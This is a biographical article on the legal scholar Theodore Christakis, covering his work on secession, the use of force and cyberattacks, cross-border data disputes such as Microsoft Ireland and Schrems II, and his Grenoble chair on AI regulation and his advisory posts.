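# Theodore Christakis: international lawyer and scholar of AI regulation

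## Who is Theodore Christakis, and what did he do in international law?

Theodore Christakis (Théodore in French) is professor of international, European and digital law at Université Grenoble Alpes. He also holds a chair on the legal and regulatory implications of AI at the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence (MIAI), a publicly funded institute in Grenoble. *Theodore Christakis*, his biography on the website of CPDP, a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, also lists him as director of research for Europe at the Cross-Border Data Forum, which works on how governments obtain data held abroad, and as a board member of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. His name comes up in debates on European AI law because he has written on two of its most contested subjects, facial recognition in public spaces and what data protection law requires of chatbots.

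He came to these subjects in mid-career. For about two decades he wrote mainly on war, secession and the UN Security Council.

### Training and the Grenoble centre

Christakis took his doctorate in 1998 at Université Aix-Marseille 3. In his 709-page thesis on self-determination outside decolonisation, he examined whether a people living inside an established state, rather than in a colony, has any right in international law to choose its own political status. Yves Daudet supervised the thesis, according to *Théodore Christakis*, an entry in Univ-droit's online directory of French legal academics. La Documentation française, the French state's publishing house, released it in 1999 as *Le droit à l'autodétermination en dehors des situations de décolonisation*, with a preface by Daudet.

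Neither the directory entry nor the CV on the website of CESICE, the Grenoble law faculty's centre for research on international security and European law, gives the date of his first academic post or of his appointment at Grenoble. In 2008 his doctoral student Coralie Hindawi defended a thesis on the use of coercion against Iraq at Université Pierre Mendès France, the Grenoble university that then housed the centre, so he had probably been there for some years by then.

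The Centre d'études sur la sécurité internationale et les coopérations européennes (CESICE) dates from 1977 and belongs jointly to Université Grenoble Alpes and Sciences Po Grenoble. Its lawyers, political scientists and economists work in three departments covering international studies, European studies and the history of human rights. Under CESICE's *Statuts* (2019), the permanent academic staff and a few elected temporary members choose the director for a four-year term. The term can be renewed once, and a further term is possible by special vote.

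Christakis directed the Centre d'études sur la sécurité internationale et les coopérations européennes (CESICE) from 1 January 2011 to 31 December 2023, according to the French government's register of research units (RNSR, *CESICE Centre d'études sur la sécurité internationale et les coopérations européennes*, 2023). He succeeded Catherine Schneider, and Sébastien Le Gal took over from him the next day. The director is now Laetitia Guilloud-Colliat, and CESICE's organisation chart lists Christakis as head of the international studies department and holder of the MIAI chair. Among recent biographies, Future of Privacy Forum's *Theodore Christakis* lists him as director, while the CPDP biography omits the post.

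### Secession: neither a right nor a crime

Christakis bases his thesis on positive law, the law that states have actually made through treaties and settled practice, whether or not it is just. He concludes that communities within a state have no right to secede, except in response to especially grave human rights violations that nothing else can remedy. But a secession can still succeed without such a right. He argues that states have knowingly left a gap in the law here, and that the outcome depends far more on fact and force than on law. In some cases, however, above all where there has been aggression, the law forbids secession outright.

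The second half of the thesis is about "internal" self-determination, or how a state governs its own people. Christakis finds no accepted right to autonomy for groups within the state, though he sees some movement toward one for indigenous peoples. He does find that treaty law gives the whole population a right to democratic government.

If the law neither grants nor forbids secession, another test is needed to determine when a new state exists. Christakis addressed this question in "The State as a 'Primary Fact'", a 2006 chapter in a Cambridge volume on secession edited by the international lawyer Marcelo Kohen. The chapter concerns the principle of effectiveness, under which a breakaway entity becomes a state when its government actually controls a territory and a population, and the old state has lost control of them.

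Crimea was an awkward case for this principle. With the Russian army's help, separatists took the peninsula within days and held a referendum on 16 March 2014. Russia annexed the territory the next day. The separatists would have met the test if it required only control, but *Self-Determination, Territorial Integrity and Fait Accompli in the Case of Crimea* (Christakis, 2015) explains why control was not enough. Christakis argues that the usual debate wrongly assumes that either a group is a "people" and may leave, or the state's territorial integrity forbids it to. Neither claim is correct in law, but governments like this choice because it lets them back separatists abroad while condemning them at home.

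Christakis starts with the supposed right to secede. Since 1945, international law has reserved "external" self-determination, the right to independence, for colonised peoples. In 1960 the UN General Assembly defined their territories as geographically separate from the country administering them. Critics called this the salt-water theory, because domination counted as colonial if it crossed a sea but not if it crossed a river. Christakis accepts that the distinction may be morally arbitrary, but states adopted it, and he thinks they had a reason, since a general right to independence would open the way to claims from some 6,000 ethnic groups. He acknowledges that UN bodies have extended the right to peoples under foreign occupation, such as the Palestinians. Crimeans, like Catalans, Kurds and Quebecers, do not have this right.

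Russia had long agreed that the texts on self-determination could not be read in a way that threatened a state's territory. Its delegate said this to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1995, and its Constitutional Court took the same position on Tatarstan and Chechnya. Christakis dates the change in Russia's position to August 2008, when it recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, some months after Western states had recognised Kosovo. He also criticises the West, and calls the 2003 invasion of Iraq unlawful, but he does not accept that one side's breach excuses the other's.

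International law does not prohibit secession in principle, so the outcome depends on effectiveness, meaning whether the separatists actually gain control. Christakis adds that the law is not neutral, because a central government resisting secession has privileges that separatists lack. His thesis also contains an exception: no secession is lawful if it results from a breach of a fundamental rule, such as the ban on aggression. The Russian intervention in Crimea therefore matters a great deal to his analysis. If Crimeans had won control by themselves, effectiveness would have been the test, but because Russian troops helped them, control alone could not make the result lawful.

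The exception depends on how closely the unlawful force and the secession are connected, which can be hard to judge, as in Kosovo. NATO's bombing in 1999, which Christakis also regards as unlawful, opened the way to a declaration of independence nine years later. Serbia did not raise this point before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, and Christakis suggests it may have thought the causal link too remote.

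Scholars have disagreed with him mostly about the human rights exception, known as "remedial secession". Its supporters rely on a 1970 UN declaration that protects the territory of states whose government represents the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour. They infer that a state which oppresses part of its people loses this protection. Lee Buchheit had argued for such a right in 1978. In his 1999 review of the thesis, Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer who has edited several volumes with Christakis, doubted that the exception was law at all, though the review's title called the book a "classic". Christakis takes a position in between, that states may have come to believe in the exception before there was enough practice to establish it. By 2015 he was calling the theory highly controversial, which was more guarded than the summary of his thesis. States remain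 divided too. In the court's proceedings on Kosovo, he counted thirteen states and Kosovo itself in favour of the theory and fifteen states against it, and the judges avoided the question in their 2010 opinion. He did not need to settle it for Crimea, since he saw no sign that Ukraine had committed massive violations there.

### Emergencies and the use of force

Christakis's first subject was the UN Security Council. His book *L'ONU, le Chapitre VII et la crise yougoslave* came out in 1996, two years before his doctorate, with a preface by Mohammed Bedjaoui, then president of the International Court of Justice. Chapter VII is the part of the UN Charter under which the Council can impose sanctions and authorise military force. In Yugoslavia, the Council used it to impose an arms embargo, to sanction Serbia and Montenegro, and to set up a war crimes tribunal, an unprecedented step. Christakis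 later wrote separately about the sanctions and about the tribunal's relations with the International Court of Justice.

This work raised the practical question of who oversees states once the Council has authorised them to use force. In a 2004 article, Christakis and Karine Bannelier, a Grenoble colleague and his most frequent co-author, asked whether the Council was a vigilant actor or a powerless spectator. In 2013 they published nine proposals for strengthening its oversight.

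His work on necessity concerns states that act without permission and plead an emergency. In 2007 he published the general report of a Grenoble colloquium of the French Society for International Law, under the title "'Nécessité n'a pas de loi'?" The title turns the old maxim that necessity knows no law into a question. A state that pleads necessity concedes that its act conflicts with an obligation, but argues that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Because a state that judges its own emergencies can excuse almost anything, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of this kind, attached strict conditions to the plea in 2001. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of other states, and a state that helped to cause the emergency cannot rely on it.

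Argentina had pleaded necessity to defend measures it took against foreign investors during its financial crisis, and arbitrators had reached opposite results on much the same facts. Christakis wrote about this split in 2007. In another essay he asked whether the whole category that includes necessity, the "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", was an optical illusion. In 2008 he published a long article on the national security exception. Governments also cite national security to defend the surveillance programmes he later studied.

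Self-defence raises a similar difficulty because a state again claims an exception for itself. When the United States and its allies bombed the armed group ISIL in Syria without the Syrian government's consent, several of them justified the strikes by the "unwilling or unable" test. Under this test, as Keinan (2017) defines it in *Humanising the Right of Self-Defence*, a state under attack by an armed group may use force on another state's territory if that other state is unwilling or unable to stop the attack effectively. Christakis rejected the test in a short article in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2017), a special issue of the Heidelberg law journal ZaöRV. The editors placed his article under "Restrictivist Positions", next to a piece by Corten.

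His objection concerns due diligence. Every state has a duty not to let others use its territory to harm foreign states, as the International Court of Justice held in 1949 in the Corfu Channel case, on which Christakis co-edited a book. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, an article by Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, quotes him as writing that the test "profoundly alters the nature of the due diligence principle". Due diligence is a duty of effort, so a government that tries its best and fails has not broken it, while one that does break it owes reparation. Under the test, a government that tried its best and failed may still face foreign airstrikes on its territory.

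Defenders of the test argue from the position of the victim state. Jochen Frowein, writing in the same issue, held that a state may defend itself even if the attack is not attributable to the state it came from. Keinan pointed to decades of practice behind the test. That argument depends on how general the practice is, and Brunnée and Toope (2017) asked whether a few, mainly Western, states can widen the right of self-defence for everyone. Tsagourias (2016) took a third position in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, finding both the test and the older approach, which requires attribution to a state, inadequate to the security threat. The argument was still open in 2019, when *Self-defence against non-state actors and why doctrinal precision actually matters*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, criticised experts for being too quick to find the test in case law.

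Although Christakis took a restrictive view of self-defence, he and Bannelier called the French intervention legal when France sent troops to Mali in January 2013. They examined the legal basis in two blog posts, the first on collective self-defence and the second on Mali's consent and the Security Council's authorisation.

### Standing in the field

He founded the European Society of International Law's interest group on peace and security and chaired it from 2008 to 2018. He spent twelve years on the governing bodies of the French Society for International Law and sat on the International Law Association's committee on the use of force. The CV on the CESICE site, last revised around the end of 2020, also lists him on the editorial board of the *Leiden Journal of International Law* and on the scientific councils of the Australian yearbook and the Belgian review of international law. By then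 he was a member of the Institut Universitaire de France, which reduces selected academics' teaching so that they can do research.

The Hague Academy of International Law asked Christakis to give its first course on cybersecurity and international law in July 2021. Invitations to teach its summer courses are among the most prestigious in the discipline, and his CV lists this one, but there is no good evidence that he gave the course. It is not among the 28 talks Univ-droit lists for him that year or among his later publications. Such lists are often incomplete, so he may still have given it.

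### The EU rules behind his later work

Most of his writing since then concerns a few EU laws and the bodies that apply them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on how companies and public bodies use personal data. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies to police and criminal justice authorities when they handle such data to deal with crime. The EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority that enforces data protection law; the French one is the CNIL. These authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to agree on common opinions and guidance.

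## How did he come to work on data and digital law?

Cyberattacks raised questions that Christakis already knew from the law on the use of force. When hackers abroad attack a country's hospitals or banks, its government wants to know what the hackers' home state owes it and how far it may go in response. Governments had asked similar questions about armed groups in Syria. In 2017 he and Karine Bannelier published a short book on cyberattacks (89 pages in its French edition). According to the abstract in International Law Reporter's *Cyber-Attacks* (2017), the book sets out the main questions in international law about the role of states and private actors in preventing and reacting to cyberattacks. They prepared it as part of a cybersecurity initiative that the French government's defence and security secretariat launched that year. According to the publication list on the CESICE site, it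 won the book award of the International Cybersecurity Forum, which the French and Estonian defence ministers presented in January 2018.

### Companies that hit back

Companies own many of the networks that hackers attack, and some companies want to "hack back" by breaking into the attacker's own network, for instance to identify the attacker or delete stolen files. National criminal law generally forbids this, but international law is less definite. Couzigou, writing in the Heidelberg journal that had published Christakis's articles on Crimea and self-defence, found that international law gives private entities no right to hack back but does not, in principle, prohibit it. The rules on force and intervention bind states, not companies. Even so, a state that knowingly lets its companies break into computers abroad may breach its duty of due diligence. Christakis had based his objection to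 the "unwilling or unable" test on the same duty.

In October 2017 members of the US Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill to shield companies from prosecution if they left their own networks to trace or disrupt an attacker. It never became law. France opposed the practice in its cyberdefence review of February 2018. Christakis and Bannelier compared the two positions in a 2018 article for the French journal *Stratégique*, and used the word "hostility" for the French position in the title.

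Bannelier spoke on the subject at a panel held on 12 November 2018 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Microsoft and the French cybersecurity agency also sent speakers. The session report, IGF's *Private Sector "Hack Back"* (2018), records agreement that hacking back should not in general be encouraged or permitted because of the collateral damage it can do, though some speakers saw a growing body of argument in its favour. On the same day, President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on online security whose eighth principle is "No private hack back". Hebrew University's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* lists CESICE among the academic supporters.

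### A proposal to move the talks

Christakis and Bannelier had by then also suggested a new place for governments to negotiate. From 2004 the UN had convened groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity, and the 2013 group affirmed that international law applies online. The fifth group failed in June 2017 because it split over one paragraph of its draft report, as Delerue explains in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. The paragraph dealt with self-defence, the law of armed conflict and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to answer another state's breach). Cuba and Russia rejected applying these rules to cyberspace, and China reportedly did too.

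On 28 February 2018 the two Grenoble lawyers published "Reinventing Multilateral Cybersecurity Negotiation" on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The full title proposes the OECD as the solution after the failure of the UN group and the WannaCry ransomware attack, which spread around the world in May 2017. The opening paragraph, reprinted in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Cyberstability Updates* (2018), lists a dozen organisations already active on cybersecurity, from NATO to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

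Because Russia, China and Cuba do not belong to the OECD, its members could agree more easily, but the states that had objected at the UN would have little reason to follow rules drafted without them. Delerue preferred to give the legal questions to the International Law Commission, whose 34 members sit as individual jurists and whose drafts every UN member can comment on. He noted that only 38 of the UN's 193 members had ever sat in one of the expert groups. He conceded that the Commission might need decades.

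Governments took neither route. In March 2026, all 193 UN members launched a permanent UN cybersecurity mechanism, according to Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026). The OECD did take up the part of the agenda that concerned companies. It gathered 240 experts in Paris in December 2018, and its *Roles and responsibilities of actors for digital security* lists hack-back among the topics they discussed.

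### The emails in Dublin

The Microsoft Ireland case led Christakis from work on attacks on computer networks to work on the data stored on them. In December 2013 US authorities obtained a search warrant ordering Microsoft to hand over the contents of an email account. The messages were on a server in Dublin, and Microsoft refused. JD Supra's *Microsoft Stands Up in Court for European Privacy Rights?* traces the controversy to the prosecutors' decision to go straight to the company instead of using the mutual legal assistance treaty between the United States and Ireland. Under the treaty, which was optional, one government asks the other to collect evidence for it, and an American request would have gone through Irish legal scrutiny. Ireland told the court that it would gladly consider a treaty request "as expeditiously as possible", according to eWeek's *Ireland Weighs In to Support Microsoft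 in Email Privacy Case*.

*Cross-Border Evidence Gathering in Transnational Criminal Investigation* (2017) addresses the general legal question of whether a state can compel someone on its territory to produce material that the person controls but stores in another country. The answer depends on where one thinks the search happens. If it happens where the data are stored, an American court was ordering a search in Ireland. If it happens where the company acts, the order was domestic, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

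A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft on 14 July 2016. It held that the Stored Communications Act, the US statute behind the warrant, did not cover emails "stored on servers located outside the United States", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *The Microsoft warrant appeal decision and US exceptionalism in a changing world*. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but thought the case was closer than his colleagues did. In his opinion, reprinted by HackerNoon as *Should American Law Apply to Conduct Occurring Abroad*, he wrote that a warrant to search a building in Ireland would plainly be extraterritorial, but that both the legal instrument and the evidence differed in this case. Littler, an American law firm, observed that the ruling left the practical problems of cross-border investigations unsolved.

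The US government took the case to the Supreme Court, and in December 2017 Christakis published a legal opinion on it. Microsoft, a party to the case, and CEIS, a French consultancy, had requested the opinion for a white paper that Microsoft had initiated, according to CESICE's *Data, Extraterritoriality and International Solutions to Transatlantic Problems* (2017). The opinion supported Microsoft's side. Christakis called the US government's arguments against the appeal ruling very fragile and discussed the harm that a government victory might do. In the last part, he argued that states could settle the problem by agreement, in ways that respected both sovereignty and human rights, and contrasted this multilateral approach with the "risky unilateralism" of the American position.

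The weak point of this argument is that requests made under treaties are slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request for evidence, which is too long for many criminal investigations. In *The Microsoft Ireland Case, The Cloud Act and the Cyberspace Sovereignty Trilemma*, De Hert and Thumfart also challenged the premise that sovereignty is territorial, and they treated companies as "motors of global regulatory change" in their own right.

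The Supreme Court never decided the question. In March 2018, a few weeks after the hearing, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the court dismissed the case as moot. Congress gave the prosecutors what they wanted on the point that Microsoft and Christakis had contested. But the Act also lets the US government make agreements under which each country's police can send orders directly to the other's providers, which is closer to what Christakis had recommended. Britain signed the first such agreement in October 2019, and he published "21 Thoughts and Questions" about it within days.

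### Caught between two laws

A European company, or an American one with European customers, could now face a US order to hand over data that EU law restricts it from sending. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data may be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But Article 48 also preserves the other grounds for transfer in the same chapter, including the Article 49 exceptions for such things as important reasons of public interest, legal claims and the protection of someone's vital interests. Whether the two laws conflict depends on how broadly these exceptions apply. A company that misjudges this risks contempt of court in the United States or, in Europe, a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

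In its 2017 brief to the Supreme Court, the European Commission had said that a transfer might be lawful under Article 49, although the exceptions must be read strictly. The EDPB took a harder line in July 2019. In a joint assessment with the European Data Protection Supervisor, it found that a CLOUD Act order without an international agreement behind it could hardly ever justify a transfer, except perhaps where someone's life or physical safety was at stake. That year Christakis wrote about the possible conflict with the GDPR in a French article for the *Revue critique de droit international privé* and an English chapter for a New York University volume. The remedy he had proposed in 2017, an agreement between governments, would satisfy Article 48 directly. In 2020 he and Fabien Terpan, another Grenoble scholar, completed a study of how the EU could negotiate such an agreement with Washington.

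The EDPB returned to Article 48 in guidelines it finalised in June 2025. It kept an international agreement as the normal route, but accepted that a company could rely on other grounds in exceptional circumstances, on a case-by-case basis.

Christakis also helped to set up the Cross-Border Data Forum, which he announced in October 2018 with two American law professors, Jennifer Daskal and Peter Swire. Swire had sat on Obama's review group. The forum looks for ways to give police the evidence they need from abroad while protecting privacy, and it published several of Christakis's pieces on "e-evidence", the EU's own plan for obtaining such evidence. Under the Commission's proposal of April 2018, a prosecutor or judge in one member state could order a provider in another to hand over data, wherever the provider stored it. The proposal made it harder for the EU to object in principle to the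 reach of the CLOUD Act.

The dispute within Europe was about who would check such orders. In October 2018 Christakis wrote about when one member state could review another's requests. In January 2020 he examined the draft report by Birgit Sippel, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, and in his subtitle he presented the choice as one between protection and efficiency. Each notification to a second state gives the person concerned another safeguard but slows the investigation. The final regulation, adopted in 2023, requires notification for the most sensitive data, except in largely domestic cases, and applies from 18 August 2026.

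### Schrems II and the regulators

Governments get data through police requests, but their intelligence agencies also collect it in bulk. In 2017 Christakis published a chapter on the legality of secret surveillance in France. In September 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch* that Britain's bulk interception lacked proper safeguards, but that the practice was not unlawful in itself. The EU's Court of Justice had been stricter about mass data retention, and Christakis used the title of his commentary to warn of "a fragmentation" of European law.

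On 16 July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data from the EU to the United States. The case had begun with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection and no adequate legal remedy. Companies could keep using standard contract clauses, but they had to check the law of the destination country and add safeguards where it fell short. In an interview published four days later, Christakis called the ruling an earthquake for data protection.

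His article of 21 July, "After Schrems II", dealt with the uncertain legal basis for data transfers and "constitutional implications for Europe". The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU Court of Justice can hold a non-EU intelligence service to standards that it can only partly apply to the French or German services.

The EDPB issued strict recommendations on the extra safeguards in November 2020. If a cloud provider in a country with excessive surveillance powers needed to read the data to process them, the EDPB could not think of any technical measure that would make the transfer lawful. It also told exporters not to rely on "subjective" factors such as how likely the authorities were to ask for the data. Christakis responded within days in three parts, on 13, 16 and 17 November, under the title "'Schrems III'?", which likened the recommendations to a new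 court judgment. In the final version of June 2021, the EDPB allowed companies to consider whether the authorities in practice applied a problematic law to data like theirs.

### Sovereignty and the "zero risk" dispute

If transferring data out of Europe becomes too hard, companies will keep it there, which some European politicians want for other reasons. Christakis discussed their aims in a book-length study, *"European Digital Sovereignty"*, in December 2020. He distinguished between the EU's power to make rules that companies adopt worldwide, known as the "Brussels effect", and its pursuit of strategic autonomy, or less dependence on foreign technology. The Brussels effect depends on foreign companies wanting to do business in Europe, but the pursuit of autonomy can become a reason to shut them out.

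OECD members adopted a declaration on government access to data in 2022, according to the OECD. Christakis had earlier proposed the organisation as the forum for cybersecurity, and the International Center for Law & Economics lists him among the experts in the process that led to the declaration.

In February 2024 he stated his position on data transfers most directly in *The "Zero Risk" Fallacy*, which the Cross-Border Data Forum published with the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by companies. He argued for a risk-based approach, in which the lawfulness of a transfer depends on how likely foreign authorities are to obtain the data and how much harm would follow, not on whether they could possibly obtain it.

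Several regulators had already rejected this risk-based approach. In April 2022 the Austrian data protection authority, ruling on a complaint about Google Analytics from Schrems's organisation noyb, found no such approach in the GDPR's rules on transfers, although the law uses one elsewhere, such as for security measures. The CNIL took a similar view that year. The regulators' textual argument is strong, and privacy advocates add that companies cannot reliably estimate how likely intelligence agencies are to take their data, because the agencies work in secret. The EDPB's 2021 text gives Christakis some support, but it calls for companies to document how a law works in practice and doesn't give them a general licence to weigh risks.

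Transferring data to the United States has since become legally easier. The Commission approved a successor to the Privacy Shield in July 2023, and on 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. Supporters of a sovereign European cloud were not reassured, because approving transfers does not limit the CLOUD Act. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French consent. He said that he could not, but that it had never happened. That record matters more to people who judge the risk by how likely access is. France's cybersecurity agency judges it by whether access is legally possible, and reserves its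 highest cloud certification for providers that non-European laws cannot reach.

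## What are his AI chair and his advisory roles?

Christakis owes his AI chair to a competition that the French state held in 2018 and 2019. President Macron announced a national AI strategy in March 2018, and that July the government invited universities to bid for a small number of interdisciplinary AI institutes. Under the national research agency's rules (ANR, 2018), each bidder had to raise two-thirds of its institute's funding from both its own resources and industry.

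Four bids reached the second round, and all four won. ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* (2018) gives Paris and Toulouse an A+, and Grenoble and Nice an A. In *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019), the French government promised them €75 million of state money over four years, within a total of at least €225 million. An international jury of thirteen, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li, had recommended the winners. Grenoble's priorities were health, the environment and energy. Law was not a priority, but MIAI had a strand on "AI and society" and planned to bring in lawyers, sociologists and philosophers.

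The Grenoble institute, MIAI, expected a budget of about €65 million over its first four years. A jury confirmed its status in September 2022, and it received another €3 million. It became one of the state's "AI Clusters" in May 2024, and Université Grenoble Alpes puts its total budget since 2019 at €212 million. MIAI has started 79 research chairs in that time, so the law chair's share is probably small.

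### What the chair does

The chair opened its website on 25 February 2020, six days after the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that set out options for a future law. In *You Say You Want AI Regulation?*, Christakis and Bannelier (2020) described the chair's mission as research on whether and how regulation can support "sustainable and ethical innovation". They wanted rules that protect fundamental rights without hindering new technology. They thought the promise by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of AI legislation within her first 100 days was too ambitious, and preferred regulation sector by sector and according to risk.

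Bannelier is the chair's deputy director. Its scientific director is Claude Castelluccia, a computer scientist at Inria, the national institute for research in digital science. The group grew out of two earlier Grenoble institutes, one for data and one for cybersecurity. In its first major paper, Castelluccia and his Inria colleague Daniel Le Métayer presented a method for assessing the impact of facial recognition. The chair's eight subjects also include chatbots, driverless cars, health, and national security. According to *What is AI-Regulation?*, the current fellows include Theodoros Karathanasis, who specialises in cybersecurity law, and Cornelia Kutterer, who worked at Microsoft for 15 years after heading the legal department of BEUC, the European consumer organisation.

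The chair first contributed to EU lawmaking in June 2020, with a response to the White Paper that Christakis and Bannelier drafted with four research fellows. In *17 Key Takeaways From Our Response to the EU White Paper*, Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues (2020) explain that they thought existing European law already dealt satisfactorily with several of the problems. They asked for consistent interpretation and official guidance, and for new rules where there were gaps. They accepted the idea of regulating by risk but wanted a better definition of "high-risk" than the one the Commission had proposed, which required both the sector and the particular use to be dangerous.

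Developers of high-risk systems would first assess their own compliance, much as the GDPR makes companies assess risky uses of personal data. Testing and certification would follow before the system went on sale, subject to conditions. The response was more demanding on compensation, calling for strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove fault, where an AI system could do serious harm, particularly in public spaces. If a hacker caused the damage and could not be found or could not pay, the company or body using the system might have to pay instead, or victims might be compensated through a scheme like those for victims of violent crime. The response also criticised the Commission's consultation for covering facial recognition only in public spaces and not its use in criminal investigations.

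The AI Act did adopt a risk-based approach, and it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. This is weak evidence of the chair's influence, because the Commission had already proposed to regulate by risk and received more than 1,200 responses to its consultation. The Commission did not adopt the chair's position on strict liability. Its 2022 proposal on AI liability kept the requirement of fault, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

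Since the Act's adoption, the chair has worked more on how to apply it. The chair contributed the sections on Articles 16 and 17 to a book-length commentary on the Act, announced in March 2025. Article 16 lists the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems. Article 17 requires them to run a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.

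Karathanasis and Kutterer also helped prepare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers can follow the code to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. The two fellows joined in autumn 2024 as experts in the plenary, where about a thousand participants could comment on drafts by independent chairs and vice-chairs. In March 2025, four months before the final version, they criticized the code's "hidden policy choices" in a paper. Christakis's chair published another paper that month, warning that companies could exploit ambiguities in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

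### The merger with a computer science project

In 2025 the chair became part of a larger one, "Responsible AI: Design, Regulation and Conformity", or RAIDAC+. Christakis leads it with Héber Arcolezi, an Inria researcher who handles the work on privacy, fairness and explainability. According to MIAI, the chair's two main aims are to develop technical methods, such as ways to train models without exposing personal data, and to turn the GDPR and the AI Act into guidelines and compliance tools for organisations. The chair plans to apply both to facial recognition in public spaces, military AI and "cognitive security", which deals with the manipulation of people's thinking.

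The chair planned to recruit two research fellows by November 2025. One would study how the AI Act fits with the EU's new regulation on sharing health data, and the other would study how member states put AI governance into practice. Two doctoral students, shared with the engineering school ÉTS Montréal, would work on explaining privacy protections and on the privacy risks of publishing brain scans.

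In 2025 the chair listed three events among its activities: a Paris conference in July involving France's ambassador for digital affairs, a meeting between the Dutch data protection authority and academics in September, and a session on emerging technologies at the Grenoble law faculty later that month. Its six selected papers that year still came from either computer scientists or lawyers, and none had authors from both fields, although Christakis had already worked with computer scientists on facial recognition. The computer scientists wrote about topics such as how anonymising data affects a model's fairness, and the lawyers wrote about the code of practice and biometric data. The old chair's website has kept its name and still publishes. In August 2026 it carried an article on the fundamental rights assessments that the AI Act requires, and in October one on public procurement of semiconductors.

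### Advising the French government

Christakis was already advising the government when he started the chair. The prime minister appointed him to the National Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, CNNum) by a decree of 29 May 2018. The council studies digital policy and publishes recommendations. It had thirty unpaid members with two-year terms, ten of whom, like Christakis, came from academia (CNNum, 2018).

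His role on the Council is the best documented of his advisory roles. He and Annie Blandin, a specialist in European digital law, led its group on online hate. Parliament was considering a bill that would make platforms remove manifestly hateful content within 24 hours. According to CNNum's *Bilan de mandature 2018*, the Council mainly objected that the bill gave private companies a task that belonged to judges. It also argued that the short deadline would tend to make companies remove lawful posts to be safe. The Council wanted more resources for the courts and better digital education instead. It published its position in March 2019 and then signed two joint letters with other organisations, including lawyers' and human rights groups.

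Parliament passed the law in 2020, but on 18 June the Constitutional Council struck down the removal duties, partly because platforms would have an incentive to remove anything that users reported, including lawful content. The National Digital Council had the same objection. It issued its positions collectively, so not every argument in them can be attributed to Christakis, although he co-led the group.

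He also led a permanent group on digital technology and "human security". According to CNNum's *Rapport d'activité du Conseil national du numérique 2018* (2019), the group was to study how digital technology and its regulation affect people's security and fundamental rights. As part of this work, the Council took part in a joint experiment by the French authorities and Facebook on hateful content, and it intended to take a position on facial recognition. It interviewed experts on facial recognition, but said the pandemic kept it from finishing the work before its term ended in 2020. Christakis returned to the subject at the chair.

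In December 2019 he joined the new national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN). The prime minister had asked for opinions on chatbots, driverless vehicles and AI in medical diagnosis. CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022) lists him among its 27 members, who included computer scientists, doctors, philosophers and business people. The pandemic soon changed the committee's plans, and by July 2020 it had published an opinion on contact-tracing apps and other digital tools for easing the lockdown, and bulletins on tracking people, disinformation and telemedicine. It had also sent its own response to the Commission's White Paper.

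A working group, sometimes with outside experts, drafts each opinion. The full committee then debates the drafts at its monthly meetings (CNPEN, 2022). Christakis was not in the groups that wrote the bulletins on tracking people and on disinformation. The committee approved the disinformation bulletin by 16 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, and did not record how each member voted. His membership is therefore poor evidence of his own views on these subjects.

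A permanent committee, the CCNEN, has since replaced the pilot. Its appointees include Catherine Tessier (CCNEN, 2025) and Serena Villata (French government, 2025), who were both members of the pilot. Christakis's biographies describe him as a member of the national digital ethics committee, but they are undated and do not make clear whether they mean the pilot or its successor.

### The OECD, London and Brussels

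His three international posts are harder to assess because biographies from the Future of Privacy Forum and the International Center for Law & Economics list them without describing what he did in each.

The OECD's December 2022 declaration on government access to data sets out principles that its members and the EU say their laws already share. They apply when police or intelligence agencies obtain personal data from companies. Access needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and prior approval under set procedures. The principles also require limits on handling the data, transparency, independent oversight and redress for individuals. Governments negotiated the declaration, which is not binding. It resembles the agreement between states that Christakis had recommended in the Microsoft Ireland case, but the similarity does not show which parts, if any, he proposed as an expert.

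The British government set up its International Data Transfer Expert Council in January 2022 to advise on moving personal data across borders after Brexit. Its members included academics and people from companies such as Google, Mastercard and Microsoft, and Christakis was one of them by May 2022. In November 2023 the council published a joint report calling for a multilateral solution to data transfers, since governments otherwise have to assess one another's laws country by country. That recommendation fits his own published position, though it was made by the council as a whole.

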